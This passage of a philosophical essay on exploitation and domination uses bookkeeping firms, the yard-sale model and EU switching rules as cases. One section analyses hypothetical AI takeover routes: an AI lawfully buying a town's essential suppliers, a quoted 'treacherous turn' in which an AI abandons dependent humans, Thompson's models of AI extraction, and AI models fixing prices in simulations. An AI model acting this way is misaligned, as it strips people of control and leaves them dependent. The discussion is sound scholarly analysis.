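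The bookkeeper is closer to Hayek's settlers than to Nozick's desert travellers. She organised her firm around a service she expected to keep buying at a reasonable price. But she won't die without it, and Hayek requires the service to be crucial to a person's existence or to what she values most. For Nozick, the vendor is like the medical researcher, since it wrote its software without taking anything other people were using. The proviso matters more for land, water and energy, which nobody can make from common ingredients.

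### Fair bets that concentrate wealth

The yard-sale model, a simple model of trade, shows that a series of fair exchanges can lead to very unequal shares. Two people start with 100 each and repeatedly toss a fair coin for a fifth of whatever the poorer one has. Each person's expected gain from any toss is zero, and neither can lose everything at once.

The first toss leaves one player with 120 and the other with 80, so the next stake is 16. If the poorer player wins it, she has 96 and is still behind. A win raises her money by a fifth and a loss cuts it by a fifth, so a win and a loss together leave her with 96% of what she had. If she starts from 80 and wins every other toss, she has about 10 after a hundred more tosses, and her opponent has about 190.

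Each player still has 100 on average, however long they play, but eventually each has an even chance of holding almost all the money or almost none. The game settles there because the stakes become negligible only when the poorer player has almost nothing left. With a thousand players of equal skill, one ends up with nearly everything.

If everyone bet freely, this outcome is just by Nozick's principle, and he lists gambling among the ordinary ways people come to own things. He concedes that we would find it disturbing if people always chose at random whom to give their money to, but he thinks real markets are different because people mostly trade for good reasons.

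He is right about that difference. Nobody produces anything in the model, whereas both sides usually gain from a real sale, so the model can't predict how unequal an actual economy will be. A sensible player would also stop betting, but most people can't stop buying and selling. The model does show that inequality need not come from anybody's talent, effort or cheating.

A small tax is enough to stop the concentration. Suppose that after each toss both players put 1% of their money into a pot and split it equally. When the poorer player has 10, she pays 0.1 and gets back 1. The tax roughly offsets her usual losses once she is down to about 33, and below that she tends to recover. It is a small example of both the correction Rawls wants and the constant interference Nozick objects to.

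### Ten bookkeeping firms

The owner's fallback fell from 3,000 a month to 500 because she let her own staff go, but it could also have fallen because of what other people did.

Suppose ten bookkeeping firms in a town each make 3,000 a month, and the vendor offers all of them the service in the same month. A firm that adopts it makes 4,500 after the fee, a gain of 1,500. But each adoption lowers by 250 what any firm in the town could make without the service. As firms stop employing bookkeepers, fewer people train for the job, the local college closes its course, and clients get used to having their accounts overnight.

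| Firms that adopt | Each firm's fallback | Most the vendor can charge an adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | no customers |
| 1 | 2,750 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 1,750 | 3,250 |
| 9 | 750 | 4,250 |
| 10 | 500 | 4,500 |

If all ten adopt, each firm's fallback ends up at 500 a month. The vendor can then charge every firm up to 4,500, and at that fee the ten together make 5,000 a month, down from 30,000. An owner who kept her bookkeepers while the other nine adopted would make 750, only 250 more than if she had joined them, so it isn't fair to tell an owner who adopted that she should have been more careful.

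The owners needn't have been short-sighted either. Suppose they can see all this, and each thinks there is a probability *p* that the vendor will later charge the most a firm will pay, which leaves the firm with only its fallback. If all ten adopt, each can expect

4,500 × (1 − *p*) + 500 × *p*

a month. That is more than 3,000 only if *p* is below 37.5%. But an owner deciding for herself compares adopting with refusing, given what the others do. If nobody else adopts, she does better by adopting as long as *p* is below about 86%, and if all the others adopt, as long as it is below about 94%. So when *p* is anywhere between 38% and 86%, each owner does better by adopting whatever the others do, and all ten do worse than if nobody had.

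This is a problem for the nonworseness claim, which applies only to deals that harm nobody else. Each adoption lowers the fallback of nine other firms by 250, though none of them would notice so small a change.

Nozick would reply, correctly, that no firm had a right to a town full of trained bookkeepers, and that people may leave a profession or stop hiring whenever they like. But the Chamberlain example is persuasive partly because we assume the fans got what they wanted, and these ten owners didn't. Nozick himself explains how this can happen. He says people can't be relied on to preserve a pattern voluntarily, because they would all have to want it, know how their own actions affect it, and coordinate with strangers. He meant this as an objection to patterns, since it implies that a state would have to impose them. But it also means that when people fail to preserve something, we can't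 infer that they didn't want it.

### Trade between people and AIs

Some writers expect future AI systems to own property, sign contracts and sell their work, but disagree about whether people should worry if the AIs prosper. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, distinguishes violent from peaceful human disempowerment. He would object to AIs seizing power. If instead they gain legal rights and slowly come to own and decide more through lawful trade, he thinks the result is probably good, or at least morally neutral.

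Barnett compares humans to landowning aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost their dominance, but many stayed rich or grew richer because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Humans could likewise have a shrinking share of a much larger economy. Barnett also thinks it would be wrong to hold sophisticated AIs back merely because they aren't biological. We let children grow up and use their freedom to become powerful, and he sees no reason to treat an AI with a similar kind of mind differently.

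Besides relying on Nozick's principle, Barnett says it would be bad if lawful trade left a large fraction of people destitute, whoever caused it. But he expects there to be so much wealth that it will be easy to provide for everyone through dividends, welfare payments, family, charity, and jobs in which customers prefer a human.

Critics doubt that trade will protect people who have only their work to sell. The usual argument that it will rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in a day a person can prepare 2 sets of accounts or translate 10 pages, and an AI system can prepare 1,000 sets or translate 2,000 pages. For each page translated, the AI gives up 0.5 of a set of accounts, while the person gives up only 0.2. If she translates all day and swaps each page for 0.4 of a set, she ends up with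 4 sets instead of 2, and the AI gives up 0.4 of a set per page instead of 0.5.

Under the principle, she gains something, but not necessarily enough to live on. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $20 a day, nobody will pay more than a cent for a page, and her ten pages bring in 10 cents. The critics' favourite example is the horse, which could still pull a cart after engines arrived, but in most places its work no longer paid for its hay and pasture. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960.

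A defender can answer that computing power will stay scarce, so its owners will use it for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to people at decent wages. That may hold for a long time. But if computing power is scarce because land and electricity are, AIs and people will bid against each other for both. Imagine a valley of 100 fields, each of which feeds ten people who together can pay at most 5,000 a year for it. The operator of a data centre offers 20,000 a year per field. Each farmer who accepts gains 15,000 and threatens nobody. After 40 farmers accept, the valley grows food for 600 people instead of 1,000. If the same thing happens everywhere, the other 400 can't simply buy food from the next valley.

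At this point the outcome probably violates Nozick's proviso, since people who can't get food are worse off than they would be if nobody owned the land. He doubted that the proviso would matter in practice, because buying up a scarce thing raises the price of what is left, which makes it very hard to buy all of it. But the rising price hurts the 400 people long before anyone owns every field.

Like Barnett's aristocrats, the farmers in this valley do very well because they own something the newcomers want, while people without land lose. Humans now own almost everything, and AIs competing with many copies of themselves might earn little more than they cost to run, in which case the profits would go to the AIs' human owners. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who owns land and shares when the trading starts, and Barnett's comparison is a poor fit for people who own neither. They would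 depend on welfare and charity, and so on other people's continued willingness to pay for them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that this willingness would last. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and governments need human workers. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending, which comes mostly from that income, makes up around 70% of the economy. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate its citizens and listen to them, and it would have much less reason if it lived on taxes from AI profits.

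In their account, nobody has to seize power. Firms that keep close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more willing to use AI, as in the ten-firm town. Pressure in one area spreads to others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money influencing laws and public opinion.

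The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities, even as the economy as a whole grows. Barnett accepts relative disempowerment but would condemn absolute disempowerment, so part of the disagreement is about whether the first leads to the second. Early prosperity wouldn't settle this, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

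*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path, in which capable AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to pay for basic needs. It classes the risk as unintentional. Most complaints about single offers are therefore hard to apply, because there may be no offerer who took advantage of anyone.

These are arguments about a future economy, not measurements. The steady share of income going to labour shows that earlier machines didn't have this effect. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into harder ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work.

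In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the scenario leaves out society's resistance. He argues that its feedback loops all make matters worse and none slows the decline. When people's position declines, they reinterpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, and historical trends often reverse for such reasons. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology opens a door, but people still decide whether to go through it.

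The criticism is fair about the scenario's confidence, since any forecast that ignores strikes, elections and bans is too neat. But Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they answer that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. The door metaphor doesn't fully address this answer, because each of the ten owners decided for herself whether to go through, and they had no way to decide together. Jedlička is probably right that people would eventually look for one, so much depends on how early they do. If the owners meet when two firms have adopted, eight still employ bookkeepers and every firm has a fallback of 2,500, but if they wait until all ten have adopted, the fallback is 500.

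## Whether an AI that always asks for consent can still dominate

In gradual disempowerment scenarios, people lose influence without anyone setting out to take it. One response is to build AI systems that never do anything to people without their consent. Such an AI wouldn't steal or use force, but it could still gain control of what everyone needs and then refuse to supply it.

### Boundaries as a safety rule

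Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to respect people's boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Andrew Critch, who defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a network firewall and a national border. To respect a boundary such as a person's skin, an AI has to know where the skin is, but it doesn't need a full account of human values.

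The researcher who writes as davidad wants AI to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". In Lakin and davidad (2024), *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says he hopes to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. Consent matters because people sometimes want others to cross their boundaries. His example is a patient who lets a surgeon cut out a tumour, an operation that an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent. Critch hopes to describe "boundary protocols" that would handle such cases, but davidad doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics.

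According to davidad, an act pierces a boundary if it makes the simplified model that represents the boundary predict less accurately. For example, we normally assume that a person can walk out into the street. He applied this definition to some awkward cases in the comments under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*.

| Act | Does it pierce a boundary? |
|---|---|
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while she is inside | Probably |
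| Destroying all her food sources without touching her | Almost surely not |
| Keeping back a cure while she dies | Definitely not |
| Offering her a bad trade that she will accept because of an advert she just saw | Definitely not |
| Showing her the advert | Maybe |

He calls advertising a weak point of the concept. Because of cases like the food sources, he also thinks designers must add a few positive goals, such as providing clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere.

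A simpler rule would be that an AI must never touch a person's body, property or data without her agreement. Neither Critch nor davidad proposes exactly this, but it is easy to test, and most people would consider an AI that always obeyed it well behaved.

### A town that signs every contract

Suppose an AI system can own property and earns money by designing machines for clients. It moves into a town with one supplier each of water, power, food and medicine.

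1. It offers the owners of the waterworks more than anyone else would. They sell and retire.
2. It runs the waterworks well and cuts the bills. Households sign one-year contracts.
3. It buys the other three suppliers in the same way.
4. The former staff take better jobs elsewhere. The AI replaces the old equipment, which it now owns, with machines that only it can run.
5. The households' contracts expire, and the AI may renew them, change the price or refuse.

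| The AI owns | Household's monthly bills | Share of its needs the town could meet without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 100% |
| Water | 840 | 75% |
| Water and power | 780 | 50% |
| Water, power and food | 720 | 25% |
| All four | 660 | 0% |

Every deal follows the consent rule. The AI paid for everything it owns, and each purchase saved every household 60 a month. The old waterworks was a monopoly too, but its staff lived in the town, and the council could have hired them to keep the pumps running. If the rule also protects the AI's property, the townspeople can't take the waterworks back, because the AI doesn't consent to the transfer.

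A commenter on the boundaries compilation describes the same thing on a larger scale. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The commenter says this would respect everyone's boundaries and still be an "evil treacherous turn".

Another commenter replied that a promise gives the other person a piece of yourself, so an AI that agreed to support people and then broke the agreement would be stealing from them. That may be right, but the town's AI keeps every promise it makes, and its contracts end by running out, as the bookkeeper's did.

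The town illustrates what a commenter on Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) calls the nearest unblocked strategy. If a rule blocks one route to a goal, a capable agent takes the closest route the rule leaves open. An AI that wanted to control the water but couldn't seize it would buy it instead.

The positive goals that davidad adds would stop the AI from letting the town die of thirst. He also wants to keep superintelligent systems contained and extract only plans for bounded tasks over limited periods, so an AI built to his design wouldn't own a waterworks. The example is therefore a stronger objection to the simple rule than to his whole plan. But even if water and food were guaranteed, an AI that owned everything else could set the terms on which people worked, travelled and heated their homes.

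### Whether the AI dominates the town

In Philip Pettit's 1996 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this definition to algorithms. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit adds that the dominator must know it has this power, because someone who doesn't know he could interfere isn't, strictly speaking, able to.

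He cares most about the choices that matter for living well in a society, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and getting material resources. People have enough protection in these choices if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A town councillor who wants to regulate the AI, but whose children drink the water it supplies, has good reason to defer to it.

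In Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), domination requires that people depend on a relationship, that the other side has more power in it, and that no effective rules limit how that side uses its power. All three conditions hold here. Lovett measures dependence by how much people would lose by leaving, and the town would lose everything.

The town is about as vulnerable as anyone can be, in Nicholas Vrousalis's sense. If an AI raised its prices because nobody could leave, it would be exploiting the town. Merely switching everything off would leave the townspeople far worse off, but it wouldn't be exploitation, because the AI would gain nothing from their weakness.

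### Whether refusing to supply is interference

The AI never takes anything from the townspeople. It can only stop selling to them, which isn't obviously a power to interfere in their choices.

On Pettit's account, an agent interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as replacing it. In one of his examples, an employer can fire a worker for speaking out about the government. The employer dominates the worker even if he lets the worker speak freely, and his only power is that he can stop providing a job.

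If withholding wages can be interference, so can withholding water. The AI could announce that it will cut off water to anyone who votes to regulate it. People could still vote that way, but they would face a severe penalty. So an AI that may refuse supply for any reason can penalise almost any choice, whether or not it ever does. A shopkeeper can also ban a customer for his politics, but a customer with another shop nearby loses very little, and Pettit says people may not need protection against relatively trivial penalties.

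The commenter's AI is harder to classify, because it stops selling water to everyone and attaches no condition. Pettit defines options as things that are up to the person choosing. Buying water from the AI was never up to a household alone, since the AI also had to be willing to sell. By that definition, the AI removes no option when it stops selling.

Niko Kolodny objects, as Pettit reports it, that interference is always either an invasion of someone's body or property or an act that leaves her choices worse than she is entitled to. The AI invades nothing, so anyone who wants to call the shutdown interference must first show that the townspeople are entitled to its water, just as Wertheimer's test for threats requires us to settle who owes what. Oddly, the town can then complain of domination more easily on the day before the AI stops than on the day after. Afterwards, the town's best complaint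 may be that the AI abandoned people who relied on it, which is closer to Robert Goodin's view of what we owe to the vulnerable.

A libertarian can say that the AI violated no right. The owners chose to sell, the contracts ended on the agreed date, and the AI may do what it likes with its own pumps. This answer is weakest for water, given what Nozick says about waterholes, and strongest for medicine, which other people could in principle make. Cato Unbound's *Liberal Republicanism, Moving Pictures, and Why Freedom Isn’t the Same as Goodness* (2010) also rejects Pettit's contrast between liberals, who oppose interference, and republicans, who oppose domination, because it leaves out people who oppose both.

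The libertarian answer shows that the AI has stolen nothing, but that makes the townspeople free only if freedom just means that nobody violates your rights. G. A. Cohen's example of a prisoner is a problem for that definition, because the prisoner is unfree even though his guards have every right to keep him locked up.

### The firm or the system

So far the AI has acted for itself. If a company owned it and could overrule it, the company would dominate the town, just as the vendor answers for its pricing software. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will, so governing by algorithm could reduce domination. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must be able to influence the bank's officials equally, or the algorithm may pass on the will of the people who made it.

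Making an AI obedient doesn't remove the domination either, because it gives the power to whoever gives the orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a near-monopoly on very powerful aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals its designers intend, would give its holder more power than any existing technology does, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much.

An AI that nobody can overrule may have no interests, meaning that nothing is good or bad for it. On Pettit's account it could probably still dominate people, since a company can, and a company presumably feels nothing. An AI that pursued goals and took into account that the town couldn't leave would plausibly count as dominating it. An AI with no more will than a thermostat couldn't dominate anyone, though it might be just as dangerous.

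Kolodny would reach a different conclusion. He thinks people's main complaint is against being another person's inferior, and only natural persons can be superiors. He calls it a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body, and requiring superiors to be natural persons would seem to exclude an AI as well. But he accepts that being "subject to alien power" may be objectionable too, so the town could still have a complaint. He also thinks inferiority is less objectionable when something tempers it. Icardi, in *Relations of Inferiority*, gives as examples power that is only episodic and differences in regard that arise by chance in a single encounter. Power over the town's water would not be episodic, because the town needs water every day.

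In his *Replies* to critics, Kolodny describes Icardi's suggestion that Dorothea Gädeke's idea of "systemic domination" covers unequal power without an identifiable dominator. The idea might suit a town that came to depend on AI through thousands of separate decisions, but it would be less help to someone who wanted to know whom to hold responsible.

Suppose the townspeople gain a switch that lets a majority overrule the AI. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this kind of solution can't work. People are free from domination by their government only if they have the power to resist it, but that power also lets them dominate any individual. With 1,000 households, 501 could vote to cut off one. Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that the republican requirements are inconsistent. The town could reduce the problem by building the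 switch so that it can only change the terms for every household at once, though a majority could still choose terms that suit large families and ruin small ones. Even so, most people would rather depend on neighbours who must live under the same terms than on an AI that doesn't have to.

### A benevolent AI

Perhaps the AI is kind and will never refuse anyone. Republicans would compare it to the kind slaveholder, who is still a master.

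Human masters can change their minds, but an AI's kindness might be more dependable. If its designers could prove that it will never cut anyone off, it couldn't interfere at will, and the proof would work like a law. This would require that the town know about the proof and be able to check it, and that nobody be free to retrain the AI. No current developer can offer such a proof. Until someone can, the town is relying on the AI's good character. That is much better than relying on a bad one, but it doesn't protect the councillor if the AI's character changes.

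### An AI that gains when people prosper

The economist Henry Thompson has a more hard-headed defence. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc. Thompson starts with a world in which people can punish theft, then weakens their position step by step. As long as people lose less by punishing the AI than by putting up with theft, their threat to punish it is credible, so the AI trades instead of stealing. This is the only version in which people have the kind of effective limit on the AI that Lovett asks for.

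Next, suppose the AI is too strong to punish and people can't escape. It can take everything now, which ruins people's reason to produce, or take a moderate share every year, as a tax. Thompson shows that it prefers the tax if

*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *S* is what it gets by taking everything, *s* is what it gets in each later year, *T* is the yearly tax, and *δ* is its patience, meaning how much a gain next year is worth to it compared with the same gain now. Suppose *S* is 100 and *T* is 40.

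| What the AI gets each year after taking everything (*s*) | Patience needed to prefer the tax (*δ*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 or more | no amount is enough |

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But its patience would depend on what it expects to happen to it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT after less than two years, and an AI that expected to be withdrawn as quickly would have reason to take what it could get now rather than wait.

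The model also assumes that *T* is larger than *s*, so that leaving people productive always gives the AI more in later years than ruining them. This is reasonable if the AI needs human work. But if it can take the mines, run them with its own machines and get 50 a year, it does better by taking everything, and the more it values later years, the stronger its reason to do so. Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, but that defence fails if another machine costs less than a person needs to live on.

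Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He says it would have little reason to steal, though it might cause harm as a side effect, and that people might be able to pay it to stop. It isn't clear what they would pay with, because the commenter's AI has already automated the economy and people have nothing left to sell to it.

An AI that follows the consent rule can't steal or tax, but if it is the only supplier, it can get a similar result through its prices. A household that pays 2,000 a month for what used to cost 660 loses 1,340 a month, the same as if it were taxed that amount. On Thompson's argument, such an AI still has a reason to keep its customers alive and working, as long as their work is worth something to it.

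But his model is about welfare, so it doesn't answer the objection, which was about freedom. He says himself that the same logic covers enslavement, since a patient owner would provide health care, food and education if that increased what it could extract.

In his bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no reason to care about their future output. People can then produce just enough for themselves and wait for the AI to pay in advance for anything more. The AI pays if *β*, which measures its patience over the wait, is at least *I* / *E*, where *I* is what it gets by ignoring people and *E* is what it gets from trade. If ignoring them is worth 30 and trade is worth 40, *β* must be at least 0.75. Only people who can feed themselves can make this threat, and the people in the town can't feed themselves.

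### Rivals that compete for customers

Thompson's other defence is competition. If several equally strong AIs each control an area, people can move their productive capacity from one that takes everything to one that takes less. The condition is the same as before, except that *s* is now what the AI still gets each year after people leave. The more easily people can leave, the lower *s* is, and the less patient the AI has to be for the condition to hold. If hardly anyone can leave, *s* stays high and the threat of losing them does little to restrain the AI.

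Competition is the best of the three defences, because it reduces domination as well as poverty. If four AIs sold water in the town, a councillor who annoyed one of them could switch to another. *Republican Freedom* (MacGilvray 2022) reports Pettit's view that markets don't threaten freedom directly because they impose no alien will. Nobody decides a price that many buyers and sellers produce together, but a sole supplier sets its own price, so Pettit's defence of markets doesn't cover the town. MacGilvray thinks where a constraint comes from matters less than whether it makes a person less fit to be held responsible for what she does, so he would presumably worry about some competitive markets as well.

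Thompson assumes that the rivals don't collude and that people can move between them. Neither assumption is safe. In Andon Labs' simulations, AI models running rival vending machines repeatedly fixed prices, and although a household can move its savings to another supplier, it can't do the same with its water pipes. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires all three of these failures: no credible punishment, no exit and an impatient AI. His list looks incomplete, because an AI that no longer needs people can make that outcome likely without being impatient.

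### A stronger consent rule

The AI never did anything to a household without its agreement, but it changed what each household could fall back on. A stronger rule might forbid worsening another person's fallback without her consent. Under this rule, in the town of ten bookkeeping firms, the first owner to adopt the AI service would have needed the agreement of the other nine, because each adoption lowered their fallbacks by 250.

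Requiring consent from anyone whose fallback would drop would forbid much of ordinary life. Suppose a new bakery sells bread for 3 a loaf and the old one charges 4. Five hundred customers who each buy 20 loaves a month would together save 10,000 a month. But the old baker's fallback would drop, so he could block the new bakery or demand a share of the savings. Even a customer who simply stopped eating bread would need his permission. The rule would give every shopkeeper power over his customers, so it would not prevent domination. The commenter who raised the nearest unblocked strategy also warned that an AI that enforced boundaries would encourage people to describe whatever they wanted as a boundary violation. A rule about fallbacks would invite many such claims.

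A narrower rule might apply only to necessities. It would forbid anyone to gain so much control over water, food, power or medicine that their refusal to supply it would leave people without enough to live on, unless everyone who would depend on them agreed. The rule would allow the new bakery, but the AI would break it by the time it bought its last supplier, and unlike each of the sellers, it could see how much it already owned. Lovett accepts, in the review that prompted MacGilvray's *Response to Frank Lovett’s Review of Liberal Freedom*, that protecting people from domination will sometimes mean restricting market freedom, and necessities seem a reasonable place to do so.

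The narrower rule still causes a problem when a seller wins customers fairly. Suppose the AI buys nobody out but offers cheaper power than the town's old station, and households switch one at a time, each saving 60 a month. If the old station needs 300 customers to stay open, the AI would have to refuse the 701st household that asked to switch, because too many of its neighbours had already done so.

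## What to change when an offer fails a test

If the AI power company turned away the 701st household, it would protect the town, but that household would go on paying 60 a month more than it had to. Most rules against bad offers have this drawback, because they take away an option someone would have accepted. Wertheimer therefore distinguishes the moral *weight* of exploitation (how wrong it is) from its moral *force* (what the parties or the state have reason to do about it).

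Suppose a shop sells a $15 snow shovel for $30 after a storm. Joel Feinberg thought that any wrong in such a sale is "free-floating", because the sale is bad for nobody. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation replies that the shop could have charged $15, so the buyer has the same grievance as the hiker who paid $1,000 for water. But her grievance doesn't show that the state should act. The state can't make the shop sell her a shovel, so it may seem odd to forbid a sale that both of them want. Allen Wood adds that stopping an exploitative deal can leave the vulnerable person worse off than the exploitation would.

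### Wrongs that outsiders should allow

In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (2019), David Faraci defends the view that an exchange can be wrong even though third parties shouldn't prevent it. In his example, an employer offers a poor man a full-time job at a wage that doesn't cover his food and shelter. She could pay more and still make a profit, but he accepts because he has no better option. Faraci thinks she wrongs him, but that nobody else should do anything that would make her withdraw the job.

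This can look inconsistent, because we usually want people to stop wrongs. If a surgeon is about to kill one patient to save five others, most people think that he is acting wrongly and that bystanders should stop him. Faraci explains the difference by looking at what each person is able to do. He starts from three claims:

- Making other people better off is good but optional.
- Nobody may divide gains unfairly if a fair division is possible and permissible.
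- Nobody may force a person to do something she is free not to do.

The employer could hire the man at a fair wage, so it is wrong for her to hire him at an unfair one. Outsiders can't bring about the fair wage, because it would be wrong for them to force her to hire anybody. They can only choose between a badly paid job and no job for him, and he is better off with the job.

Matt Zwolinski finds it strange that helping someone a little should create a duty to help more. Faraci agrees that it would be bizarre to require people who give anything to charity to give 10% of their income. But he points out that the employer also produces something with the worker, and the question of how to divide it fairly arises only once they have produced it.

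Faraci's view also avoids the awkward result that Ferguson's solution had for the ice sellers. On his view, a friend should let them drive to Raleigh, but they still do wrong if they charge an unfair price there.

Faraci thinks the worker still has a complaint even though he agreed to the wage. If you owe someone $100 and they accept $50 because they can't get more from you, you still owe them the other $50. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument because it assumes that a fair wage is owed like a debt, which defenders of low wages deny.

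Faraci assumes that any intervention would make the employer withdraw the offer, but accepts that real interventions may not. A minimum wage doesn't force anyone to hire, but if an employer would rather pay it than lose a worker, the worker keeps his job at a better wage. So outsiders usually need to find out whether an intervention would make the stronger party withdraw.

Wertheimer argues that a monopolist, such as a sole rescuer, will probably offer a reasonable price if he may not charge an exorbitant one, because he can still make money at it. Sellers in a very competitive market have no such room to lower their prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that intervention may also be justified because a buyer may know that a bad deal is better than no deal without knowing that better deals exist.

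### Matching the remedy to the fault

If the vendor threatened to wipe the bookkeeper's records unless she renewed, a court should let her out of the renewal. Cancelling the contract works less well if the vendor has removed the download feature, because she still couldn't leave with usable records. The court would do better to make the vendor restore the download, and then let her decide whether to keep the service.

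If she signed only because she couldn't survive the eight months it takes to rebuild, there may be nobody to blame, and cancelling the contract would take away her best option. She needs a better alternative, such as a loan to cover the 10,000 she would fall behind while rebuilding.

When the division is unfair, the remedy is a limit on the price. The state could forbid a fee of 4,000, or it could allow the fee but refuse to enforce the contract. Refusing to enforce it is gentler because the offer stays open. The owner could pay 4,000 this month and stop as soon as she found something better, and the vendor couldn't sue her for the remaining fees.

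Limiting the price does little about domination. A vendor that had to charge 1,100 could still answer her calls last, or make her sign away her clients' data. Reducing its power over her requires either someone else who can block its decisions, such as an independent arbitrator who approves changes to the contract, or a second supplier she can turn to.

### A fee cap or portable records

Suppose the town caps the vendor's fee at 1,100, which equally splits the gains over the firm's old fallback of 3,000. The firm makes 3,900 a month if the vendor stays and 500 if the vendor leaves.

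The town could instead make the vendor hand over the firm's records in a form that other services can read. With a complete copy, the firm could make 2,500 a month without the vendor. Suppose the copy has gaps and the firm makes only 2,000. The highest fee the owner would pay still drops from 4,500 to 3,000, without anyone setting a price.

| Remedy | Firm's profit if the vendor stays | Firm's profit if the vendor leaves |
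|---|---|---|
| None, at the renewal fee | 1,000 | 500 |
| Fee cap of 1,100 | 3,900 | 500 |
| Portable records | at least 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Both | 3,900 | 2,000 |

If the vendor charges 3,000 whenever it can, the owner does better with the cap alone than with the records alone, as long as the chance that the vendor stays is above about 44%. The vendor should stay, since it would still make 900 a month from her. But the town's figures could be wrong, and if serving her costs 1,300 a month instead of 200, the vendor would lose money at the cap and leave. To set a fair cap, the town has to know the vendor's costs and what the firm would make with and without the service, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate.

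The town can require portable records without knowing any of these figures. But the records won't help most of the vendor's customers if no rival service is any good and few bookkeepers are looking for work. Portable records also don't make the division fair, because at a fee of 3,000 the vendor still takes the whole gain. The town should probably start by requiring portable records, since mistakes in that rule do less harm, and add a cap on the fee if the vendor's costs are easy to check.

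### The EU's switching rules

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) requires something like the portability remedy. Since 12 September 2025, its rules have applied to "data processing services", which include cloud computing and some online software. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch, and must give her at least 30 days to retrieve her data (text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The provider must move the data within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible, according to Linklaters' *EU – The “Data Act”* (2024).

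From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching at all, according to the European Parliament's summary. Techzine's *EU Data Act in force as of today* (2025) reports that large technology companies were already dropping their data transfer fees.

The Act doesn't limit what a provider charges for the service itself. Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't ban fixed terms or early termination fees either, though a disproportionate fee may be open to challenge. If the owner signed for two years at 3,000 a month and wanted to leave after four months, the remaining fees would be 60,000. A right to switch would be worth little to her if she had to pay all of that. The Mondaq copy of Goodwin's briefing reports that some large vendors still demand the fees for the rest of the term, and that others now bill a year in advance.

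Lawyers also disagree about what rights the Act gives customers. DLA Piper (2025) reads it as letting them end a contract whatever its terms, even one signed before the Act's start date. Greenberg Traurig, in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, considers it unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only have her data moved. The firm also considers it unsettled whether the rules cover many online software services, so the bookkeeper can't be sure that they cover hers.

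The EU is now revising the Act as part of a wider package on digital rules. According to Greenberg Traurig, a draft by the Council, which represents the member states, would expressly allow proportionate early termination penalties. The draft would also exempt small and medium-sized providers from most switching duties under contracts signed by 12 September 2025, unless they supply basic computing infrastructure. If the bookkeeper's vendor is a small company, it could ignore those duties until her old contract ran out. She would probably get the switching rights by signing the renewal she wants to avoid.

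None of these changes is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. That position is expected in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

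### Price limits, unfair contracts and duties to supply

More than thirty American states have laws against price gouging. California, for example, generally limits increases to 10% after a declared emergency, with an exception for sellers whose own costs have risen. These laws risk keeping supplies away. They also usually apply only during a public emergency, so they leave out cases of dependence like the bookkeeper's, where the emergency affects only her firm.

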